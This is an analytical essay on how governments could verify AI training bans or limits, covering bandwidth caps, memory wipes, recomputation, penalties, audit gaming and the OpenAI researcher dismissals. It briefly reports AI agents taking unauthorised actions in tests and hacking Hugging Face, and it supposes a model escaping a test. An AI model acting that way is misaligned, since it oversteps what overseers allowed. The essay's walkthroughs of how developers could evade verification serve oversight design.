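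When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This is the most concrete rule so far, but it is one of the hardest to check because an inspector would have to see inside another country's military command systems. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

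None of these announcements mentions declaring compute or inspecting a data center, but an incident alert is itself a small declaration. If American officials reported that a model had escaped from a test, Chinese officials would soon want to know whether the report was complete, and the two governments would have a practical reason to discuss evidence. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

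### Objections on both sides

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Su says Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". China has nevertheless updated its own framework for AI risks, so rejecting an American plan does not mean it dismisses the danger.

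The export controls, which the United States tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, make the objection stronger. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a limit on training that might make the American lead permanent while the United States restricts the chips China would need to catch up. Inspections could seem equally one-sided if the United States had better intelligence about where to send its inspectors. China raised a similar complaint in the 1990s, when it opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty.

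Some Chinese experts nevertheless favour evidence over assurances. Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, begins *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and to experts in China, American models like these can seem the most pressing reason for verification.

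American officials see China as the danger. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the same trip that Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also report accusations of AI theft. A government that suspects its rival of stealing models will be reluctant, even with good splitters, to let that rival's computer into a room that holds its own model weights.

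In a 2025 interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, Vice President J. D. Vance raised a different worry, that China might keep going if the United States paused. Verification could address this worry by showing whether China had paused too. It does much less to address Bessent's or Su's concerns, because a government that believes its safety depends on staying ahead, or that a limit would keep it behind, has reason to refuse even a limit that both sides could check perfectly.

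## Could a ban on training be checked sooner than a limit on it?

A verifier could probably check a ban on training years before it could check a limit, though nobody has yet demonstrated either check on a large cluster whose owner was trying to cheat. Under a ban, the verifier only has to confirm that the chips run models from an approved list. Most proposed methods rely on the fact that training a large model moves far more data between machines than answering questions does. That difference is shrinking as developers find ways to train with less communication.

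### Why a ban is simpler

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) separates inference-only verification, which aims to show that monitored chips run only inference with permitted models, from training verification, which aims to show that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui calls training verification "arguably more technically demanding", but it would let some training continue.

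An approved model is a fixed file with a known hash. To check one of Larkfield's answers, the verifier reruns the request with the listed weights and code and checks whether the answer matches. The verifier doesn't have to work out what an unfamiliar program is for. This matters because, by Rice's theorem in computer science, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way.

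Training is hard to check because the weights change at every step, the developer writes its own code, and a convincing record might be forged. Baker and colleagues list constraints that could expose forged records, such as that successive changes to a model's weights should not be too similar, but they say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. A limit also requires the verifier to add up the operations in each run correctly, which a ban does not, because any training would violate it.

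A ban is also possible without these tools, but it would be crude. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that if governments agreed to such a pause now, they would probably have to switch the data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. With verification tools, the data centers could reopen and serve customers.

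### Narrowing the links between racks

Chips sit in racks, cabinets that may each hold the equivalent of about 100 H100s. Two networks connect the racks. The back-end network carries the updates that keep the copies of a model synchronized during training, and the front-end network carries questions and answers. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes physically removing the back-end network. Developers would then have to rewrite some of their inference software, because it sometimes uses that network to move a model's working memory of a conversation between racks.

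Removing the cables would achieve little on its own, because the front-end network is also fast. It can carry about 1 terabyte per second per rack, by one very rough estimate, compared with 4 for the back-end. The verifier would therefore also cap front-end traffic at a rate that lets answers through but delays training updates.

Suppose Larkfield is training a model with a trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a full update is 1 terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. A training run needs at least thousands of updates, one after another, and sending even a thousand would take more than three years. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes and takes less than a thousandth of a second to send.

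| What crosses the link | Size | At 4 TB a second | At 10 MB a second | At 100 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 1,000 tokens | 4 KB | Instant | 0.4 milliseconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Compressed training update | 27 GB | 0.007 seconds | 46 minutes | 3 days |
| Full training update | 1 TB | 0.25 seconds | 28 hours | 116 days |

The compressed update in the table follows the method used for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers sent updates only once every 30 steps and shrank them 146-fold. If a step on Larkfield's model takes ten seconds, each rack would compute for five minutes and then, under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, spend 46 minutes sending the result. That cap would slow training only about tenfold, compared with about 900-fold for a cap of 100 kilobytes a second.

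How tight a cap ordinary customers could tolerate therefore matters a great deal. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, favors a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. Clymer divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google reported processing each month by the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents it had in late 2025, and gets about 20 kilobytes of text a second for each rack. This is probably too low, because Google announced the token figure in May 2025 and its traffic grew quickly afterwards. The calculation also covers only text. Models that generate video and agents that watch a computer screen need far more, so the tightest cap would in effect ban those products too.

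It is unclear how well low-communication training works for the largest models. Covenant-72B's developers trained only 20 copies of the model in parallel, while a frontier data center would need thousands, and they did not compare the result with the same model trained in the ordinary way. Clymer finds the evidence more convincing, and thinks that occasionally merging separately trained copies could cut the bandwidth needed at least a thousandfold.

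Slowing the declared chips also brings diminishing returns if some chips are hidden. If a share h of all computing is hidden, and the cap slows training on the rest by a factor s, the remaining training speed is

speed = h + (1 − h)/s

where 1 is the speed without a ban. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that only 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. A thousandfold slowdown on the declared chips would then slow training overall about 500-fold. Clymer assumes 5%, partly because intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden military equipment only to within a median error of about 15%. At 5%, the same cap slows training overall just 20-fold, and a much looser one that slowed declared chips 20-fold would still achieve half of that.

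### Wiping the memory

Even a slow link eventually lets a lot of data through, so the verifier could also wipe each rack's memory on a schedule. Amodo is testing wipes that use the same check as Cankaya's design, in which random data fills the memory and the verifier asks for it back (samdorey, *Memory Wipes*). The approved model then reloads through a faster channel that carries only files on the list.

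Wiping works best together with a bandwidth cap. The most data a rack can take in between wipes is

data received = bandwidth × time between wipes

With a cap of 10 megabytes a second and a daily wipe, up to 864 gigabytes can be transferred between wipes, which is most of a full update to Larkfield's model. Wiping every six hours reduces the maximum to 216 gigabytes. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, even a daily wipe keeps it below 9 gigabytes.

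The wipe also has to be almost complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each could hide a small, 1-gigabyte model in 0.005% of its memory. Clymer therefore wants proof that the wipe covered more than 99.99% of memory, and doubts whether verifiers could get such proof on hardware that only the developer fully understands.

In Amodo's first test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Both figures are far too high. At that speed, a rack wiped every day would have no time left for work, and 100 terabytes could hold 100,000 models of the size Clymer worries about.

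Much of the problem seems to come from the rack's solid-state drives. Keeping them outside the racks would avoid the leftover 100 terabytes and, going by Amodo's figures, might shorten a wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of a rack's working time, and a wipe every six hours would take up 12%. Another idea is to reuse the fast back-end cables to connect each rack to the verifier's own servers, which could fill the memory with random data, perhaps within minutes. Both times are projections, and Amodo's first test remains the best evidence of how long a wipe takes.

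### Putting bounds on each job

Reuter and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2026. The developer would commit to fixed weights and fixed inference code, then divide all its traffic into separate jobs, each of which has to satisfy three bounds:

size of input ≤ A, size of output ≤ B, operations ≤ C

Anyone with the committed weights and code must also be able to reproduce each output from that job's input alone. The bounds are large enough for any ordinary request but far too small for training.

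A very long request of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes. Reproducing the final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens, a small run by today's standards, would take about a million times as much input and computing. Dividing the training into small steps wouldn't help a cheat much, because each step needs the state left by the previous one. For Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, the weights and optimizer state come to 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the long request. Clever engineering might shrink these numbers, but a cheat would have to shrink them by a factor of one million to ten million to match the long request.

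The main attraction is that the developer can keep its secrets. The verifier checks only sizes, hashes and the amount of computing, so it doesn't have to read the developer's program. The developer can own the machines that rerun the jobs, and its weights never enter a room that contains a rival's computer.

Checking only a random sample of jobs keeps the cost low. Suppose those machines have 1% of the data center's computing power and need ten times as much computing as the original chips to repeat a job. They can then check one job in a thousand, so a developer that ran 3,000 forbidden jobs would have a 95% chance of getting caught. If each job processed at most a million tokens, those 3,000 jobs would cover at most 0.3% of the trillion-token run.

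This works only if the committed weights stay fixed. If Larkfield could swap in new weights freely, every job could satisfy the bounds while the model kept improving between jobs. The verifier therefore has to control which weights enter the approved list without seeing them, and it is not yet clear how the verifier could be sure that a secret set of weights belongs to the model that passed the tests. Bandwidth caps and wipes might help by making a swap slow and easy to notice.

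### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and inference, which all these methods depend on. Most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at a task, which are inference, and a smaller part into adjusting the weights. Clymer warns that a developer could use its declared chips for the attempts and a small hidden cluster for the adjustments. If 5% of its chips were hidden, training might continue almost as efficiently. The formula above would then be too optimistic, because it assumes the declared chips contribute nothing to training on the hidden ones.

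Clymer thinks verifiers could prevent this with any one of three measures, given current training methods, provided it was strict enough.

| Measure | Strictness Clymer considers necessary | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that declared inference accounts for the chips' work or memory | More than 95% of computation | No robust demonstration when Clymer wrote |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes | 24 hours per wipe in Amodo's first test |
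| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Less than 0.01% of output able to carry hidden data | About 1% in the prototypes Clymer considered |

For the first measure, the verifier would rerun sampled requests, estimate how much computing or memory all the declared requests needed, and compare the total with what the chips could supply. This is an easier version of the earlier accounting problem, because inference on a known model is more predictable than a mixture of experiments. Recomputation may be closer to its target than the table suggests. The 1% comes from approximate matching, and Cankaya's exact reruns would leave far less than 0.01% if they worked as well on a production cluster as they did in tests on small models.

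Clymer first called the feasibility of all this an open question. After talking to more people, Clymer added a note saying that developing the measures at short notice is feasible, and that recomputation and the memory check are "probably workable".

Any of the three might delay training by at least a year while developers looked for ways around it. That estimate assumes that AI systems are not quickly inventing new algorithms themselves. The assumption looks weaker since METR found it plausible in November that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Algorithmic research might also not need large training runs. Larkfield's chips would fill about 1,000 racks, and Clymer suggests that a rack could train a model about the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, every few hours. A cap on traffic between racks would not stop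 experiments that fit inside one rack, which only recomputation, wiping or the accounting check could catch.

Permitted work can also help build a better model later. While Larkfield serves an approved model, it collects its customers' corrections and the model's own solutions to hard problems. It could save these and train on them at a hidden site or after the ban ends. The serving jobs would pass every check, because the approved model really did run. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of growing inference depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve outside users or as part of a more complex training program inside the lab. A replayed answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require rules about what companies may store and auditors to enforce them.

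A ban on training also does not stop existing models from becoming more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that capability increasingly comes from the deployment stage, where developers let a model reason for longer or build software around it to make it an agent. An agreement meant to hold AI at its present level would need separate rules for these improvements.

### The price of stopping all training

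Larkfield used 130 million of its 216 million chip-hours on training and experiments, and 70 million on inference. Under a ban, it would have to nearly triple its inference or leave more than half its chips idle. Other companies in the same position would also be looking for inference customers.

A ban would also hinder safety work. If a model already in use turned out to help people make weapons, its developer couldn't retrain it to refuse. Researchers could still test models and study their internal workings, but they couldn't train one to see whether a new method made it more honest. Exempting such work would bring back the need to verify training, since someone would have to confirm that the exempt run was what the developer said it was. A practical compromise might allow safety training only at a few small sites with inspectors inside. The cap on research computing that Larsen and Dean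 propose avoids an outright ban, but it depends on auditors who can recognise capabilities research.

### Should governments bet on it?

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Lui, writing on 1 December 2026, sees growing interest in this sequence among people who work on verification, but warns against committing all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification. Lui does not consider inference-only verification useless or argue for rushing into training verification instead.

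The warning should be taken seriously partly because nobody knows which rule governments will want. If the United States and China would accept a limit on training but not a ban, a device that blocks all large-scale training would be of little use to them. Amodo similarly asks for many teams building for different claims, with "radical optionality" as the goal.

Much of the work needed to check a ban on training would also help check a limit on it. A chip registry, network taps, secure rooms and exact recomputation are useful for checking both training and inference. The exceptions are the bandwidth caps and the removal of the back-end network, which work by making large-scale training impractical. These are also among the simplest measures to build, so a government that prepared them and never used them would lose relatively little. Starting with inference also gives the two sides a system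 to operate while the harder tools mature. The danger is mostly political. Once companies had rebuilt their data centers around a ban, they might find it hard to go back, and governments might let the work on verified training lapse.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that neither kind of rule has to wait for new technology. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and could read their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could check a limit on training as well as a ban, and hundreds of researchers would find it hard to hide a secret project from them. But each country would have to let its main rival into its most valuable laboratories, which the technical methods are meant to avoid. Inspectors inside known companies also wouldn't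 find a separate program on hidden chips. If political leaders were frightened enough to accept the loss of secrecy, Whole-Lab Inspection would be the fastest way to start, and the devices could replace some of the inspectors later.

### What engineers have tried so far

The trials are still very small. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with the approximate recomputation test of Karvonen and colleagues on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, a newer chip than the H100. Amodo is also working on hashing traffic and measuring power.

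Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which Lucid is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded institute that uses its clusters for live work. The equipment has to establish where the chips are, whether their use matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute's team chooses how to attack the equipment, from forging power readings to physical tampering, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The results will be public even if the equipment fails.

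Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be a good result for a first trial, but on a cluster of Larkfield's size, a 10% error could hide 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training a quarter. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

Lucid also offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. According to Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program*, the site has one cabinet, no network for training and no guaranteed GPUs. Engineers can practise installing sensors there, but they can't test whether a bandwidth cap would slow a real training run.

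Amodo grades the field in a regular status report, the Verification SITREP. According to Lucid's summary, the algorithms for recomputation have made significant progress, but almost everything else needed for a working system is behind. The security of the recomputation machines, the reporting of results, the checks on how engineers install the taps, and physical security are all "not on track", and attempts to defeat recomputation have not started. Amodo and Lucid both build these tools and would benefit from more money for the field, so they have a reason to present the problem as solvable but unfinished. However, the poor grades cover some of Amodo's own work, which makes them more credible than praise would be.

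Ansari reviews twenty ways to govern inference. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or use, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Nobody has measured the overhead of a complete system, but there are rough figures for some of its parts. Setting aside machines for recomputation might take 1% of a data center's computing, and a daily wipe, projected to last 43 minutes, would take 3%. Thinking Machines Lab puts the overhead of exactly repeatable calculation at about 5%, while DeepSeek reports almost none. Together these would take between 4% and 9% of the data center's output, before paying for taps, guards and inspectors. That would be a modest loss compared with leaving the chips idle.

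Clymer, who studied the question for about a week, thinks governments might need a year to install the stricter measures, starting from working designs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want three years just for a proof of concept of private training proofs, and Harack and colleagues expect verification of what data centers compute to take about five years of serious effort. Lucid's 18-month project will test only sixteen chips. A government that wanted to ban training in 2027 would have to plan on switching off data centers or using human inspectors, and add the devices as they became ready.

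## What happens when a declaration is false or cannot be confirmed?

The penalty for a false declaration should outweigh what the developer gains from it, but a failed check alone doesn't prove that the declaration was false. Most of the penalties available today are too small to deter a large violation, and there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether a mismatch in a compute account comes from a mistake or a lie.

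### How large a penalty has to be

The condition that Cankaya applies to cheating governments also works for companies, with the amounts in dollars:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If the verifier catches a false declaration 95% of the time and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $950,000, which deters only developers who expect to gain less than that from the false declaration. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A company that devoted 69 million chip-hours to a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would expect to gain more than $950,000, so the fine alone would not deter it.

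This arithmetic assumes that the developer keeps its gain even when it gets caught. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking companies that fine-tune models for customers, considers the case in which the cheat loses the gain as well. The condition is then

penalty ÷ gain > (1 − P) ÷ P

where P is the chance of detection. At 95%, a $1 million fine deters gains of up to $19 million, twenty times as much as before. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter a gain of $100 million.

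| Chance of detection | If the developer keeps the gain | If it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $333 million | $233 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 95% | $105 million | $5.3 million |

In AI, it is hard to take away what a company gains by breaking the rules. A regulator can order the company to delete a forbidden model, but the researchers will remember what they learned from it. Most real cases would fall between the two columns.

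The EU's fines are much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying incorrect information. If Larkfield's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. That would be enough to deter a false declaration worth up to $570 million to Larkfield if the chance of detection were 95%, but only up to $180 million if it were 30%.

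Personal liability is different because executives must serve any prison sentence themselves. Knowingly making a materially false statement to an American federal agency carries up to five years in prison. An executive who willfully certifies a false periodic report to investors faces up to 20 years. Larsen and Dean's plan to move compute reports into financial disclosures would expose executives to such penalties. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew, which is difficult if the false entries came from staff several levels below.

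Larger penalties can also lead the verifier to audit less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies training one AI system to audit another, calls this the "paradox of penalties". Suppose an audit costs a regulator $1 million, and catching a violation is worth $20 million to it. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 5% of declarations are false. If a higher fine pushed cheating below that level, the regulator would audit less until cheating returned to about 5%. A law could avoid this by fixing the number of audits in advance.

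### Audits a company can see coming

The chance of detection also depends on how much the company controls. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports to a regulator in twelve rounds and can choose what to report and when. The simulated reports cover the fairness of content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act, but a developer could use similar tactics when declaring its compute. The results below are for an audit every third round.

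| What the company does | Result | Similar tactic in a compute account |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates by five percentage points every time | Caught at the first audit | Always counting some capabilities research as safety |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Usually caught at the first or second audit | Choosing the most flattering way to convert between chips |
| Reports figures that are two rounds old | Caught much later, if at all | Delaying the entry of unfavorable jobs |
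| Exaggerates, but bases the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Never caught | Moving jobs to where auditors can read fewer records |
| Exaggerates only in rounds without an audit | Never caught | Returning chips to research between audits |

The smaller sample helps the company because it makes the regulator allow for more random error. With 1,000 cases the regulator tolerates a gap of about 3 points, but with 100 it tolerates almost 10, so a 5-point exaggeration passes. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this tactic at the first audit. Auditing every round after a suspicious gap halved the harm from constant exaggeration. Neither policy caught the company that knew when to expect audits and was honest only then.

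Secret audit dates would make that tactic risky. Burnat and Davidson expect secret dates to help but did not simulate them. If a regulator secretly picks four of twelve rounds to audit, a company that cheats in one round has a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round. The chance that at least one cheating round is audited rises to 75% if the company cheats in three rounds and 97% if it cheats in six.

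An even better schedule is for the verifier to choose which weeks to examine after Larkfield has committed to its log for all of them. The rules should also set definitions and conversion ratios before the period begins, and count missing records as failures so that a company gains nothing by keeping fewer records.

### Why a mismatch does not prove cheating

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. Larkfield may have lied, a memory error may have changed a number, an engineer may have recorded the wrong batch size, or the verifier's software may have a bug. *ReplayAudit* compared ordinary matrix multiplications on a processor and a GPU and found that between 0.042% and 0.195% of the numbers differed, although nobody had cheated. That is roughly 7,000 to 33,000 mismatches in an output of 16.8 million numbers. When the multiplications used exact whole-number arithmetic, all the numbers matched.

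Honest companies can also classify the same work differently, a problem that Casper and colleagues tried to solve with their accounting principles. Some statements are too vague to check. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 developers about their models and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of methods and lack of access. A claim that fails this kind of test is unconfirmed, but it may still be true.

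Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose one declaration in 100 is false, and a check flags 95% of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 declarations, it flags 95 false ones and 495 honest ones, so a flagged declaration has only a 16% chance of being false. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags it, that chance rises to 78%, and a third flag raises it to almost 99%. The checks have to use different evidence, such as a rerun followed by power records, because rerunning a job with the same faulty software would repeat the same mistake.

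False alarms also limit how often a verifier can audit. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network in which volunteers' computers run AI models for others, and anyone caught cheating loses what they have at stake. In its model, a computer that serves 2,000 jobs a day must have at least 0.0079% of them audited to deter cheating, or about one every six days. If audits wrongly flag one honest job in 1,000, the network can audit up to nine times that often without punishing too many honest participants. If they wrongly flag one in 100, any audit rate high enough to deter cheating would punish too many.

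A cheating developer can exploit this uncertainty by blaming every discrepancy on a malfunction. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if the verifier accepts such excuses, but that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. If Larkfield's reruns normally fail once in 10,000 attempts and then start failing once in 500, the change needs an explanation even if each failure looks accidental.

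### From a question to a sanction

Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that reliably attributes a mismatch to error or malice, but leaves its design open because it is partly a political question. The procedure could have five steps and involve more people in the decision as the consequences become more serious.

| Step | What happens | Who decides at home | Who decides between companies | Who decides between states |
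|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The developer explains the mismatch by a deadline | Auditor | Shared auditor | The verifying government's technical team |
| Larger sample | The verifier checks more records from the same chips and dates | Auditor | Shared auditor | The same team, up to an agreed limit |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit the site, examine equipment and interview staff | Regulator | Shared auditor, if the contract allows it | Joint commission or international body |
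| Finding | A ruling of error, violation or unresolved | Regulator, with appeal to a court | Arbitrator named in the contract | Joint commission or the body's board |
| Sanction | The developer or state pays a penalty or loses a benefit | Regulator or court | The other companies | Governments |

Suppose one of 300 sampled records from Larkfield fails its rerun. Larkfield blames a memory error, so the auditor draws 3,000 more records. If the new failures are scattered across unrelated jobs and machines, the explanation is plausible. If they all come from the same 5,000 chips during the same three weeks, the auditor has good reason to ask for an inspection.

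Deadlines matter more here than in nuclear inspections. The IAEA took about nine months to go from the first discrepancies in North Korea's declaration to a formal finding, while the largest developers could finish a forbidden run in days. The verifier should therefore be able to order the developer to preserve its records and stop the disputed job immediately. If Larkfield turned out to be innocent, it would lose about 0.16% of its computing for the quarter from a week's pause in a 2,048-chip job.

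Some cases will stay unresolved. A verifier could then count the disputed chip-hours as restricted work without accusing anyone of fraud. If Larkfield couldn't account for 3 million hours, those hours would count towards its cap on capabilities research. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) finds that checks with imperfect detection can still encourage honest reports if the verifier also rejects whatever it can't confirm. Counting unexplained hours this way would give Larkfield a reason to keep good records, though it would also penalize it for honest accidents.

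### Sanctions at home, between companies and between states

Losing permission to operate would hurt a large developer far more than a state fine. At its average revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion in 11 days if it had to stop all sales. The United States has no general licensing law for AI developers, but in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A regulator might hesitate to force a withdrawal over a false compute report, because innocent customers would lose the service too. Suspending only new training would be easier to justify.

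Companies that have promised to slow down together can exclude one that cheats, or let their own promises lapse. Exclusion does little harm to a company unless membership brings something valuable, and if the promises lapse, everyone loses the slowdown. Deposits held by a neutral agent would allow a smaller response. If each company deposited $500 million and lost it when found to have cheated, even a 30% chance of detection would deter cheating that gained a company up to $150 million. In an antitrust case, the deposits would also be further evidence of an agreement between competitors.

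In a dispute between states, no court can force a government to pay if it refuses. The injured government can suspend its own obligations, cut off the supply of chips or withdraw from the agreement. A chip embargo works only against a country that still depends on the supplier, and the United States has already restricted much of what it could threaten to withhold from China. Withdrawal ends the inspections, as happened with New START. A more measured response would let the injured side exceed the limit by as much as the violator did. Harack and colleagues note that whether states will accept an agreement can depend on whether they can tell that others are complying. States will also want to know how they may respond to a violation.

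The White House accord includes no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the one-page document contains no enforcement mechanism. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) says it leaves the policing to the companies. If an auditor found that Larkfield had broken such an accord, the finding would go to Larkfield, which could correct the problem, dispute it or do nothing. The penalty in the formula would then be bad publicity, if the finding became public, plus any penalties under other applicable laws.

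David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that those laws take effect only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. This would stop a company from hiding a finding, though it would not create a fine.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

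Employees can reveal what a company's records omit, such as a hidden data center or an order to mislabel jobs. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. A company can therefore greatly reduce its risk of being caught by intimidating its staff, even without altering its logs.

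In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not publish the details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of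 leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting, that Wang had asked for its removal, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. It also says Balesni removed sensitive details from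 documents before sharing them and kept managers informed. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. Constantin reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

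The case matters for verification even if OpenAI was right, because staff who deal with auditors need to know what they may disclose. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals left other staff unsure what was allowed, and they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. An audit contract could list which records staff may share and with whom, and forbid the company to punish anyone who follows the list. It should also give staff a confidential way to contact a regulator. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect someone who takes the same concern to a private evaluator like METR.

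A company has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, since an employee could give a competitor valuable algorithms and call it whistleblowing. Sending whistleblower reports to a few vetted recipients protects both this interest and the interest in exposing false declarations better than letting employees choose whom to tell. A report should lead to a query or an inspection, not directly to a sanction, because whistleblowers can be mistaken.

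### Could the verifier abuse its power?

A verifier that could read every log, message and line of code at every AI company would be dangerous. Its staff could sell secrets or read customers' conversations, and a government could use it to harass a company it disliked. The June export controls show how much power the American government already has over a developer. The administration has also kept its August framework for reviewing frontier models private, which adds to the concern. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, argues that a government body reviewing these models must itself be open to public oversight.

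The best protection is to prevent any verifier from seeing everything. Random samples limit how many records anyone reads, and a sealed room can release only a verdict. Cankaya suggests that a developer could require inspection teams to include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The verifier's requests should also go into a committed log, so that a court or legislature could later check whether an official had looked up a particular customer. Officials who misuse their access should face personal penalties, as should executives who lie.

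These safeguards work better against theft than against unfair enforcement. A government could sample every developer at random and then pursue mismatches only at companies that had criticised it. Publishing the number of queries, inspections and findings for each company would expose this pattern, and an appeal to an independent court would give the company a remedy. Both depend on courts and a press that the government doesn't control. In a country without them, companies would have good reason to fear the verifier, and the case for giving the work to an international body would be stronger.
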